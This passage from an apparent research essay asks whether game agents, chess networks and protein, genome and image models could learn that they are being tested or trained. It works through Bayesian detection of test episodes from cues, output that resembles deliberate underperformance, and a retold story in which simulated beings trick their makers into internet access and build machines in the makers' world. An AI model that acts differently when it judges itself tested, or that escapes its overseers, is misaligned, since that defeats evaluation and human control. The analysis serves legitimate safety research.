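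The same arithmetic applies if the hidden setting is whether an episode is a test. Suppose that 10% of episodes are tests. Some cue, perhaps an unusually tidy starting position, appears in 90% of tests and 5% of other episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 are tests and 90 of those contain the cue, while 45 of the other 900 contain it too. An agent that sees the cue should therefore give the following probability to being in a test:

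P(test | cue) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose there is a second cue that is just as common in tests and just as rare elsewhere, and that the two cues are independent within each kind of episode. If both appear, the probability is

P(test | both cues) = (0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.081 / 0.08325 ≈ 0.97

| What the agent has seen | Probability of a test |
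|---|---|
| Neither cue checked yet | 0.10 |
| First cue present | 0.67 |
| Both cues present | 0.97 |
| One present, one absent | 0.17 |
| First cue absent | 0.01 |

Two fairly ordinary cues are enough to make the agent almost certain, although tests are rare and neither cue is conclusive. The cues' independence matters because if the second came from the same cause as the first and always appeared with it, the probability would stay at 0.67.

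To do this, an agent needs only a running total of the log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], which starts at about −2.20, rises by 2.89 for each cue that appears and falls by 2.25 for each that does not. A recurrent network could store this total as a single number, and a probe could probably find it.

To recognize tests, the agent would only need a category for episodes that differ in some way that affects its predictions or rewards, and it could have that category without the word "test". This would be a modest kind of process inference, and the agent would not learn from it what a test is for, who runs it or what they are testing.

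The theory requires the true setting to be among those the agent trained on. If every training episode is of the same kind, the agent in effect starts with a probability of 1 that the next one will be too, and no cue can change that. A robot that has only been in a simulator has had no chance to learn which signs distinguish a simulator from the real world. It could still infer this by more general reasoning, but not through the mechanism that Ortega and colleagues describe.

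In an experiment in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent has to cross a 10 × 10 grid to a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 evaluation layouts, but only half the time in deployment. Suppose an agent trained on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment layouts and had some reason to tell them apart. Guardrails would raise the probability that a layout was an evaluation from 0.5 to 0.67, and their absence would lower it to zero.

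An agent trained only on the evaluation layouts could not learn this. It might still fall into the lava at an unguarded bridge, because it had learned to steer by the blue tiles and the bridge has none. Someone who saw only that the agent behaved safely in the evaluation and worse afterwards could easily mistake a missing skill for test detection. To tell the two apart, researchers could raise the reward for crossing safely without guardrails and check whether the agent can do it.

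### Do chess models learn about the players?

A chess program's world is simpler than a robot's, but its training data can include records of human play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, for example, Karvonen (2024) trained small networks to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games between people. The larger network had 50 million weights. Its vocabulary was the 32 characters that chess notation requires, so it saw moves like "Nf3" but no player ratings.

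The network learned to play reasonable chess, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. A linear probe could identify the contents of 99.6% of the squares on the board from its activations, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. When Karvonen edited the activations to delete a piece from the network's internal board, 92% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board.

Karvonen then looked for information about the players' strength, which chess measures with Elo ratings. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900. He trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and it was right 90.5% of the time. With an untrained network, the figure was 69.3%, so some of the information was easy to read from the moves themselves, but training had made it much more accessible. Leaving out the players in between also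 made the task easier.

The network apparently uses this information. Karvonen averaged its activations over games between strong players, subtracted the average over games between weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations while it played Stockfish, a standard chess program, on its lowest setting. From a normal starting position, this raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the difference instead cut the rate to 11.9%. Adding it helped more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

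Karvonen suggests this may have happened because the random moves looked like the work of weak players, so the network predicted that weak play would continue. If so, it inferred something about the process behind its data and adjusted its behaviour to match. A tester who used only scrambled positions would have concluded that the network was bad at chess. This resembles deliberate underperformance on a test, but the network need not represent a test to behave this way, and it was doing what its training had rewarded, which was predicting moves rather than winning.

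This is clearer evidence of process inference than anything in the Avida case. But the network would probably have learned much the same thing from games between computer programs of varying strength, so it need not have represented the players as people.

In earlier work, Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained to play Othello represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Karvonen built his chess probes in the same way. The network predicts the moves of both sides, so "mine" refers to White on one turn and Black on the next. The labels describe the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. They are not a form of self-location, because the network is neither player.

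AlphaZero, by contrast, learned entirely from games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts on every block of the network and at many points in its training. They could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, which suggests that it was computing them and not just passing the board along. As with any probe, this does not show that the network uses the concepts. Early in training, its assessment of a position depended mainly on the number and value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way, although neither closely followed the history of human chess.

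AlphaZero also represents concepts that people had not thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that were missing from human games, and found new concepts in its internal representations. Four leading grandmasters then studied these concepts from example positions.

None of this is evidence about AlphaZero's training. In self-play, both players are the same network and both are trying to win, so there is no difference in skill for it to infer. The probes measured facts about the board, which are the same in training as in a match. Nobody used the published probes to look for a difference between training and use, so they do not place AlphaZero on even the first of the four steps. They do show that a network can develop rich knowledge of its domain with no sign that it knows anything about its own situation.

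### Knowing one's own body

Many robots have information about themselves in the form of a body model, which predicts how the body will move in response to a command. If s is the current position of the limbs and a is the command, the model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next position s′. Engineers can write such a model by hand, or a robot can learn one by moving and recording the results.

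OpenAI's robot hand had no separate body model, but it could adjust to changes in its body. In simulation, the researchers disabled a random joint after the tenth flip of the cube. Failures jumped, then gradually became less common as the hand kept working. It never did quite as well as a hand whose joint had been broken from the start, perhaps because its memory already held an estimate based on a working joint. On the physical hand, the researchers tied fingers together and put on a rubber glove. It could still make several moves, but they did not measure how much its performance dropped.

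The probes of the network's memory covered gravity, timing and the cube, but not the hand's joints, so it is unclear whether the network represented which joint had failed or just shifted to movements that still worked. Either way, it responded to a change in its own body without any verbal explanation or change to its weights.

More recent work tries to give an agent an explicit idea of itself. *Marti-5* (2025) describes a program that receives the complete state of its environment, including its own state, as a list of numbers. It chooses among simple actions such as moving left, moving right or staying put, and receives +1 for winning an episode and −1 for losing. The list doesn't mark which numbers describe the program. According to the paper, the program discovers which ones do, separates "self" from "world", and learns faster and performs better as a result.

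An example shows how an agent might do this in principle, though it is simpler than the paper's own method. Imagine a game in which the input gives the horizontal positions of two paddles and a ball. The agent tries moving left and right many times and calculates, for each object i,

Cᵢ = average change in xᵢ after "right" − average change in xᵢ after "left"

C is large and positive for the agent's own paddle but close to zero for the ball and the other paddle, at least over a single step. The agent can therefore learn by experiment, without any human data, which paddle to treat as itself.

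Networks can also learn about their surroundings without a component designed for it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define a world model, separates these cases from systems whose designers decide where the world model is and how it learns. It cites Wijmans and colleagues (2023), who reported map-like representations in navigation agents that had no built-in map. An agent that represents its own location on such a map would have located itself in the everyday sense.

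These agents arguably reach the third step, self-location, but they identify themselves as a paddle, a hand or a point on a map. Situational awareness requires an agent to identify itself as the system that someone is training. Similarly, a patient can know that her leg is broken and exactly where she is in the hospital without knowing that she is in a drug trial.

An agent's model of its body differs in kind from knowledge of its training. A body model contains joints, positions and commands, and its predictions would be the same whether or not anyone was going to adjust the network's weights afterwards. The difference is even clearer in a simulator, where training changes the network that controls a simulated hand, not the hand itself. The network has no position in the simulated world, so an agent could have a perfect model of its simulated body and still have no representation of the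 network.

The agent also cannot easily extend the paddle experiment to its own training. It found the paddle by acting and watching for an immediate effect. Its actions also affect its future weights through the rewards they earn, but this happens between episodes or after a batch of them. In the training procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe, the memory returns to the same starting state before each sequence. After an update, the agent has no record of how it behaved earlier, so it cannot compare its behavior before and after.

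Researchers could remove that obstacle by letting an agent keep its memory across episodes, even when its weights change. They would train the agent to predict its own later choices, updating the weights in some blocks of episodes and freezing them in others, without marking which was which. During the updates, the agent should tend to underestimate how often it will choose recently rewarded actions. If it corrected its predictions in the right direction for actions it had not seen rewarded in earlier blocks, that would be evidence that it had a model of how reward changes its own behaviour. Such a model is much closer to knowledge of training than a model of its hand is. A probe that could tell the two kinds of block apart would not be enough, because it might only be detecting that new weights had disrupted an old memory.

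## What do protein, genome and image models learn about the people who gathered their data?

Models of proteins, genomes and images mostly learn from fixed datasets. Unlike a game agent's actions, their outputs don't affect what they see next, so anything they learn about people has to come from the data, which people chose, measured and stored.

### Learning from a fixed collection

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. Many protein language models train by masking, which Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024), in *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation*, describe as learning to predict hidden letters. The training program hides some of the letters xᵢ, and the model's penalty is

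L = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | the visible letters)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, instead predicts the next letter of DNA from the ones before it. It learned from about 9.3 trillion letters in more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). AlphaFold takes a protein's letters and predicts the positions of its atoms, having learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. Some image networks learn by filling in missing patches of a picture.

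When Evo 2 generates a new sequence after training, its input includes the letters it has already generated. During training, though, the earlier letters always come from a real genome. The model can lower its training loss by learning any regularity in the collection, whether evolution or a curator put it there.

### Which species people sequence

The public protein databases grew without any overall plan for covering evolutionary diversity (Arcadia Science, 2024). They heavily overrepresent common laboratory organisms, such as mice and the bacterium *E. coli*.

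Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that unequal sampling affects the likelihoods (probabilities) the models give to whole sequences. Proteins from some species systematically score higher, regardless of the type of protein. According to a summary on Valence Labs' website, species identity explained between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for protein type.

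Some of that could reflect real biology, since organisms in hot springs need unusually sturdy proteins. But Ding and Steinhardt attribute the bias largely to the unequal representation of species in the databases. They estimated how much data a model had on a species by counting sequences from both the species and its relatives, giving closer relatives more weight. The bias matters in practice because biologists often use likelihood to guide protein design, and favouring likely sequences can remove the rare features that make a protein stable in heat.

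The way researchers assemble a dataset can also create a shortcut. In *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists*, Hallee, Peleg and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict whether two proteins interact. Databases list pairs that interact but hardly any that are known not to, so researchers usually create the negative examples by pairing proteins at random. Real partners nearly always come from the same species, but random pairs from BioGRID, a common source of such data, do so only about 31% of the time. A network that checked only for a shared species would therefore get nearly all the real pairs right and 69% of the random ones, or about 85% overall, without learning anything about interaction.

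A probe trained on protein models' activations could predict whether two proteins came from the same species with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Controls that used only basic features of the sequences already scored above 0.7, so the models' training accounts for only part of the score. Hallee and colleagues then trained networks to predict protein interactions, using random pairs, and measured the correlation between the predictions and the truth, where guessing scores 0. The correlation was 0.71 on new pairs made in the same way, but only 0.23 when both proteins in each negative pair came from the same species. Networks trained on these stricter pairs reached 0.34 on the same test.

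The networks scored well because of how their developers had built the negative examples, and they lost much of that advantage when the method changed. Like Avida's organisms, they did not need to represent the people whose procedure they exploited.

### Traces of the laboratory

The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimentally determined protein structures, could contain more direct traces of people. Biologists often attach a short tag to a protein, commonly six copies of the amino acid histidine, to help purify it. They may then crystallize the protein to determine its shape with X-rays, and packing in the crystal can bend its more flexible parts. A network trained on the archive might learn either effect, but few if any studies seem to have tested this directly. A simple experiment would be to add the histidine tag to natural sequences and check whether the network's activations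 become more like those for laboratory-made proteins.

There is better evidence that the method used to obtain a structure leaves a trace. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) examines networks that do AlphaFold's task in reverse, predicting a sequence from a structure. Some were trained on experimental structures and others on AlphaFold's predictions for the same proteins. The two sets of structures agreed closely, but the networks trained on predictions did markedly worse when tested on experimental structures. They presumably relied on some regularity in AlphaFold's output that experimental structures lack.

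In that case, the training data contained traces of another neural network but no text about AI. Calling this knowledge of AI would be a stretch, since the networks could use these traces without representing where they came from.

AlphaFold also depends on what laboratories have recorded. Some proteins switch between shapes, and AI methods do not reliably predict the alternatives. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) attributes this partly to relying too heavily on structures in the training set.

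### Naming the dataset

Image researchers have studied how collection methods leave traces in data for longer. In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on hand-designed image features to identify which of 12 research collections a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". It did far better than chance, which they took as evidence that each collection had its own typical subjects, styles and framing.

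Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of identifying which dataset an image came from, using three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, while CC and DataComp draw on the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

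Liu and He tested whether the network had just memorised pictures by splitting photographs from one collection into three random groups and training networks to tell the groups apart. With few enough images, a network could memorise which group each belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The groups did not reflect the habits of different collectors, so there was no general difference between them to learn.

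These networks were trained with dataset names as labels, so their position was much like that of a language model asked whether a transcript is a test. Another of Liu and He's experiments used no such labels. They trained a network to fill in missing patches of pictures from the three collections, and a probe on its activations then named the collection with 78.4% accuracy. But a probe on a similar network trained only on the older ImageNet reached 76.2%. General-purpose visual features therefore provided most of the information, and only about two percentage points can be attributed to training on the mixture.

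It is disputed what the networks detect. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it is mostly image size. Pictures in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves faint patterns that depend on the original. When they gave trained networks meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. They also varied what the networks could see:

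| Material | Accuracy at naming the collection |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84–87% |
| Images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then enlarged | 68–72% |
| Only the difference between each image and its resized copy | 88–89% |
| Images grouped by visual similarity, without dataset labels | 47% |
| Guessing | 33% |

These results show that size is an important cue, but probably not the only one. Subtracting a resized copy from a picture tends to leave the edges of objects, so the difference images may still show some of the content. The 47% figure may understate how much the features reveal about which collection an image came from, because grouping by similarity puts dogs with dogs, whatever their source, and can miss less prominent information. A probe trained with dataset labels on the same kind of features reached 67%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also found differences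 in subject matter and object shapes.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that widely used image networks also encode how strongly a file was compressed and which camera model took the picture. This can affect which pictures the network treats as similar. For medical images, Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues, who identified which study a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy.

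A photograph's subject is probably better evidence about people than its size is. Participants in Liu and He's game associated YFCC with people and scenery, and DataComp with products on white backgrounds. A person can infer from this that Flickr users photograph their own lives and that shops want to sell things. The network can tell the datasets apart without these inferences, by associating weddings with one label and white backgrounds with another.

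### Encoding a bias without representing its cause

Suppose that nature produces a protein sequence x with probability p_nature(x), and that people collect and publish it with probability s(x). The model then learns from

p_data(x) = p_nature(x) × s(x) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Its training depends only on the product. Imagine two versions of a protein that are equally common in nature, but biologists have sequenced 900 examples of one and 100 of the other. A well-trained model will give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It would do exactly the same if the first version really were nine times as common and biologists had sampled evenly. The training examples are identical in both cases, so the model has no way to tell from them which is true.

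A model that encodes the bias has learned the product. To represent the sampler, it would also need a separate estimate of s(x), which it could use to work out what the data would look like if people had collected it differently. The species bias and the dataset game are evidence only that models learn the product, so they show discrimination on the four-step scale.

Biologists try to separate biological patterns from the effects of sampling. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) lists several reasons why sequence databases are unrepresentative, including the non-random choice of species, and partly corrects for this by giving less weight to sequences with many near-copies. The correction's designers knew that a cluster of near-copies might reflect biologists' interests. Large protein models do not seem to make such a correction themselves. In *From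 Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores of trained models to reduce the effects of shared ancestry and uneven sampling. The largest models then predicted the effects of mutations most accurately, whereas before the adjustment, larger models had stopped improving. This suggests that the models held useful biological information but mixed it with these biases in their likelihoods, although a separate estimate of the sampling could still exist in their activations.

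Viral proteins are another case where the effects of what biologists chose to sequence are hard to separate from biology itself. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examined ESM, a widely used family of protein models. It found a main direction in the activations that runs from familiar cellular proteins, through viral ones, to shuffled and random strings. Position along this direction closely tracks how hard it is for the model to restore hidden letters in a sequence. A protein can be hard to restore because biologists have sequenced few like it or because it evolves quickly, and its position does not show which. The direction could still help a model distinguish some tests from ordinary use, because the scrambled sequences used in those tests are already encoded as unusual.

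### Genome models can infer rules from examples

The argument about the product applies most clearly when a model processes one item at a time. If it processes many items from the same source together, the earlier ones can be evidence about how someone chose them, which may help it predict the next. The model would need in-context learning to use that evidence, meaning the ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Researchers have mostly studied this ability in language models, and some attribute it to special properties of human language.

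Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 can learn a rule from examples in its prompt. They wrote 100 rules, each of which turns one string of eight binary digits into another. One rule flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. For Evo 2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters and used another letter to separate the examples. For Qwen3, a family of language models, they used random digits. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 worked examples followed by a new string, and an answer counted only if the whole output was right. They ran eight trials for each rule and number of examples.

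With 128 examples, the versions of Evo 2 with 7 and 40 billion weights both got more than 40% right, while the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion weights, approached 35%. Accuracy generally rose by a similar amount each time the number of examples doubled. Repeating the most common answer in the prompt did not improve in this way, and the largest Evo 2 reliably beat that strategy from 16 examples onwards.

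The averages include some very easy rules. Both models were almost perfect when the output was always the same, but only about 20% accurate when it depended on all eight input digits. Evo 2 copied strings unchanged in 62.5% of trials and Qwen3 in 12.5%, but Qwen3 easily learns to copy when the examples have a more familiar layout, so the comparison does not show that Evo 2 is the better learner. Breslow and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof.

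Evo 2, a genome model, can infer some rules from examples in its prompt, which is fairly good evidence that in-context learning does not require human language. Genomes contain many repeated sequences, so training on them encourages copying, but copying alone would not work for most of the rules because the final string never appeared among the examples. Evo 2 had to infer something about how the outputs depended on the inputs, which is a limited form of process inference.

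The process was a rule for changing letters, and Evo 2 did not need to represent whoever wrote it. A biologist who saw the prompt would suspect that a person had made it, since natural DNA is not arranged as a list of worked examples. The experiment does not show whether Evo 2 registered any sign that a person had made the prompt. It also provides little evidence about Evo 2's knowledge of its own training, because a model can find a rule in its input without representing itself.

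### How to test a scientific model

None of these experiments tested a scientific model for evaluation awareness or a representation of itself, so they are not evidence that such models lack either. A direct test would need a separate measure for each step of the scale.

To test discrimination, researchers could compare genetic variants from benchmarks with variants that doctors send for analysis. They would match the two groups for gene, species, length and likelihood, then train a probe on data from some laboratories and test it on data from others, because it might otherwise only learn to recognise a laboratory's habits. An untrained network would again provide a baseline.

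Testing whether a model infers how its data was selected would require inputs that contain several sequences. One imaginary curator could choose genes because drugs act on their proteins, and another could choose at random from genes with similar biological properties. The model would be given 20 genes from one curator and then score two possible next genes, only one of which is a drug target. If it favoured the drug target more strongly after the first curator's list than after the second's, that would suggest it had picked up something about how the list was made. The researchers would still have to rule out some biological property that drug targets share and that they had failed to match between the lists.

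Self-location is harder to test without language, but Evo 2 can at least read its own writing. Researchers could train a second copy on the same data from a different random start, and have each copy write the opening of a genome. They would choose openings that the first copy finds equally likely, then add the same short stretch of DNA to each, typical of one species. Let I be the amount by which this clue raises the log odds that the first copy gives to a continuation from that species. The measure is

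D = I(after the other copy's opening) − I(after its own opening)

If the model recognised its own output, it might treat a clue placed after that output as something it had also generated, and so as weaker evidence about a real organism. D would then be positive. Because the two copies may differ in style, the researchers would repeat the test with the roles reversed and with many other copies. A consistently positive D would be evidence that the model distinguishes its own output from similar text and uses the difference, but not that it knows anyone trained it. A value near zero would be unsurprising, since Evo 2 never had to process its own output during training.

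## Could a strong reasoner infer its makers and its own position from its inputs alone?

Today's genome models and chess programs are poor reasoners compared with a human scientist, so experiments on them reveal little about what a much stronger system could work out. Suppose that such a system had no text about people or machines and tried to discover what it was, leaving aside whether training would ever lead it to try. The argument that it could succeed has five steps:

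1. Some process produced the system's inputs.
2. The inputs carry information about that process.
3. An ideal reasoner would recover this information.
4. Part of what it recovers is that someone is training a learner.
5. The reasoner can identify itself as that learner.

Nobody disputes that something produced the inputs, and image and protein datasets clearly carry traces of how people collected them. It is much less certain that a strong reasoner could go on to infer facts about its makers and its training (process inference) or recognise itself as the learner (self-location).

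### The alien message

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story, contains the best-known argument that a reasoner could learn a great deal from very little data. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. People read the changes as binary digits, which stop after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304. The digits come in groups of 32 and roughly repeat every 16,384 digits, so people conclude that they form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, two theories remain popular. One is that the grid shows a five-dimensional space, much as a photograph shows a three-dimensional one. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes in steps according to fixed rules.

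Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits a five-dimensional space in which some of the objects have moved slightly, and it looks nothing like the predictions of the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects' speed changes, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expected. Millennia later, people recognise creatures in the pictures who are trying to teach them a word for "rock". They become fairly certain that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer. Eventually they trick the creatures into giving them internet access and use it to build microscopic machines in the creatures' world. Between the creatures' first attempt at speech and the finished machines, half a billion years pass for humanity and three days for the creatures.

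In this story, humanity stands for an AI and the creatures for its makers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The people in the story complete all five steps, but they start with mathematics, telescopes, computers and a theory of evolution, so they know what a simulation is before the stars change. They also have a clue to their own position. The changes reach Earth at even intervals but look less synchronised from telescopes in high orbits, which suggests that someone is aiming the signal at Earth. People can notice this only because they can compare two vantage points, which a network that receives a single stream of inputs cannot do.

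### An ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky measures human reasoning against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It extends the arithmetic that an agent could use to estimate whether it was in a test, from weighing a few possibilities the agent had met in training to weighing every process that a computer program could describe.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. If a watch shows one o'clock, it is probably one o'clock. It could also be three o'clock if the watch is two hours slow, or ten in the morning if a friend set the watch forward as a joke. All three explanations fit what the watch shows, but the last two each need an extra assumption and so deserve less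 belief.

The theory measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program p that produces a string x on a chosen reference computer U:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Each possible process ν starts with a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit in its description halves its weight. Researchers call these starting weights the universal prior. After the inputs x₁, …, xₜ, the weight of ν becomes

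w(ν | x₁, …, xₜ) = 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x₁, …, xₜ) / Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x₁, …, xₜ)

Here ν(x₁, …, xₜ) is the probability ν gives to those inputs, and the sum runs over every process μ. The reasoner predicts the next input by averaging the predictions of all the processes, using these weights.

Solomonoff induction is the purest form of process inference because each of its weights belongs to a hypothesis about what produced the data. Unlike a robot trained only in a simulator, a Solomonoff inductor gives some weight to every computable process, so if the world is computable, it cannot rule out the true process in advance.

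Yudkowsky accepts that even for an ideal reasoner, one bit of input can't, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 2^(−500) therefore needs about 500 bits of relevant evidence to become a leading candidate. A single photograph contains millions of bits, so the amount of data is rarely the obstacle. But Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner thinks probable.

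### Many makers fit the same data

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against the claim that a few webcam frames would be enough. He accepts that the frames might show solid objects in three dimensions and an apple that accelerates, but they would not show why it accelerates. All masses might attract one another, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Occam's razor counts against Newton's explanation because it requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

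The reasoner could not confirm that objects attract each other by watching two apples. At half a metre apart, the force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 18th century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Thousands more frames of the same fall would add almost no information.

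titotal then reveals that neither of his two illustrations is a photograph. The apple comes from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and neither used Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. This is awkward for the webcam claim, but it also shows that the laws of physics and the origin of the inputs are different things to infer. A person with graphics software made these pictures. One commenter replied that the existence of a picture is itself strong evidence, because a good theory has to explain why something intelligent would make it and show it to the reasoner.

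Another commenter argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics, but declined to defend the claim about three frames. titotal conceded that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for a reasoner with only three frames. The webcam claim is therefore probably too strong. Webcam footage is also a poor example of data without humans in it, since it would usually show a room that people built.

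Suppose instead that the inputs come from a simulator. One hypothesis, R, describes only the rules of the simulated world, and another, M, adds the people who wrote it. If both predict the inputs equally well, the extra length of M counts against it permanently. M can catch up only if knowing about the makers improves its predictions. If S is the number of bits by which M describes the inputs x more briefly than R does, then

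log₂ [w(M | x) / w(R | x)] = S − [K(M) − K(R)]

For example, suppose that describing the makers adds 10,000 bits to M but saves 0.01 bits per episode by helping to predict bugs. M and R would need the same total number of bits after a million episodes, and M would need fewer after that.

A hypothesis that includes human makers would also have to beat one that simply lists the bugs. If a programming mistake lets objects pass through one wall, "this wall lets things through" is a short rule that doesn't mention programmers. People become the better explanation only when many such oddities share a pattern, such as measurements in round decimal numbers or the same mistake wherever someone copied a piece of code. A large, untidy simulator could contain many of these patterns, but chess contains very few. Its rules are arbitrary enough to suggest some kind of history, but many histories could have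 produced them, and none makes any difference to the next game.

Simplicity also depends on the reference computer. According to the *Treatise*, any string has complexity 1 on some computer. The usual answer is to require a "natural" computer without such built-in biases, but "natural" has no rigorous definition. Changing computers alters K by at most the length of a program that lets one imitate the other, so enough evidence will normally outweigh the choice. But if two stories about the makers predict exactly the same inputs, no evidence can separate them, and the choice of computer may decide which one the reasoner believes.

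### Information that nobody can extract

No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because no program can work out in general which other programs will ever finish. Real systems can only approximate it, perhaps poorly. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist who writes as OneManyNone, distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a reasoner could infer in practice. A map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the universe has existed. Cleverer methods have solved much larger maps exactly, so this kind of obstacle can sometimes be overcome. OneManyNone admits that the difficulty of such puzzles does not prove that learning about the world is equally hard.

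Simulators usually get their randomness from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a starting number into a long series that looks random. Once the series was much longer than the program and the starting number combined, it would no longer look random to an ideal reasoner. Finding a short rule behind apparent chance would give the reasoner a fairly good hint that its world runs on something like a computer.

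A real reasoner's chances depend on the random number generator. Python uses one called the Mersenne Twister, and anyone who knows how it works can reconstruct its internal state from 624 successive outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for a good cryptographic generator. An agent would also have a harder job than a codebreaker, because it sees only the effects of the numbers, such as a slightly heavier cube, and never the raw numbers themselves.

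OneManyNone also doubts that a system could be superintelligent and know nothing. On this view, intelligence consists largely of stored, reusable abstractions. Built-in assumptions could help, but they are also knowledge and have to come from somewhere. If this is right, a chess program would have trouble forming the idea of a programmer, even if its games contained evidence of one.

Abstractions can carry over between subjects, which makes this point less decisive. OneManyNone gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that could classify images reasonably well with few changes. Similarly, a system that had encountered many kinds of simulated creature might develop useful concepts of agents, goals and errors without being trained on any text about people.

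### Would the data reveal that anyone was training on it?

A reasoner could discover that people had gathered its data without learning that they were training a network. Biologists collected many protein sequences before protein language models existed, and those sequences would be the same if nobody had ever trained a model on them. By Yudkowsky's condition, they therefore carry no information about the training, and no amount of intelligence could extract any.

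The way a training program presents the data is better evidence. A masked protein model always receives sequences with some letters hidden at random, and neither evolution nor a sequencing machine would normally hide letters this way. An agent in a simulator may find signs that its world keeps restarting. An ideal reasoner might consider that something is testing whether a predictor can restore the hidden letters, though damage to the data would be a simpler explanation. Information about what happens to the predictions would help it choose between these explanations, but a masked model receives none because the training program calculates the score outside the network.

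Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered reasoners in a similar position in a 2016 essay on the universal prior. Some of the short programs the prior covers would simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, produces very complex patterns. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu thinks it likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere in such a universe. Those agents might then wonder what was running them.

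Christiano later retold the argument as a story in the comments on Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). A civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, with only 22 states. Turing machines do not seem natural or important to them, but they have simulated huge numbers of other civilisations and know that about one in a million invents something similar. The discovery is therefore a clue, though not proof, that they exist inside someone else's calculation. They try to influence whoever is running the calculation by controlling the machine's output.

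Cohen objects that the inhabitants cannot tell what the output is. A Turing machine of this kind does its work on some tapes and writes its results on another, which it never reads, so nothing on that last tape can affect the world they observe. Even if they knew everything else about the machine, they would still not know its output instructions. Cohen's example has 80 of these with three options each, which gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities (about 10³⁸) and no reason to favour any of them. If they assume that someone is running them to make predictions, they can infer only that the output has so far matched some stream of data in a world with computers.

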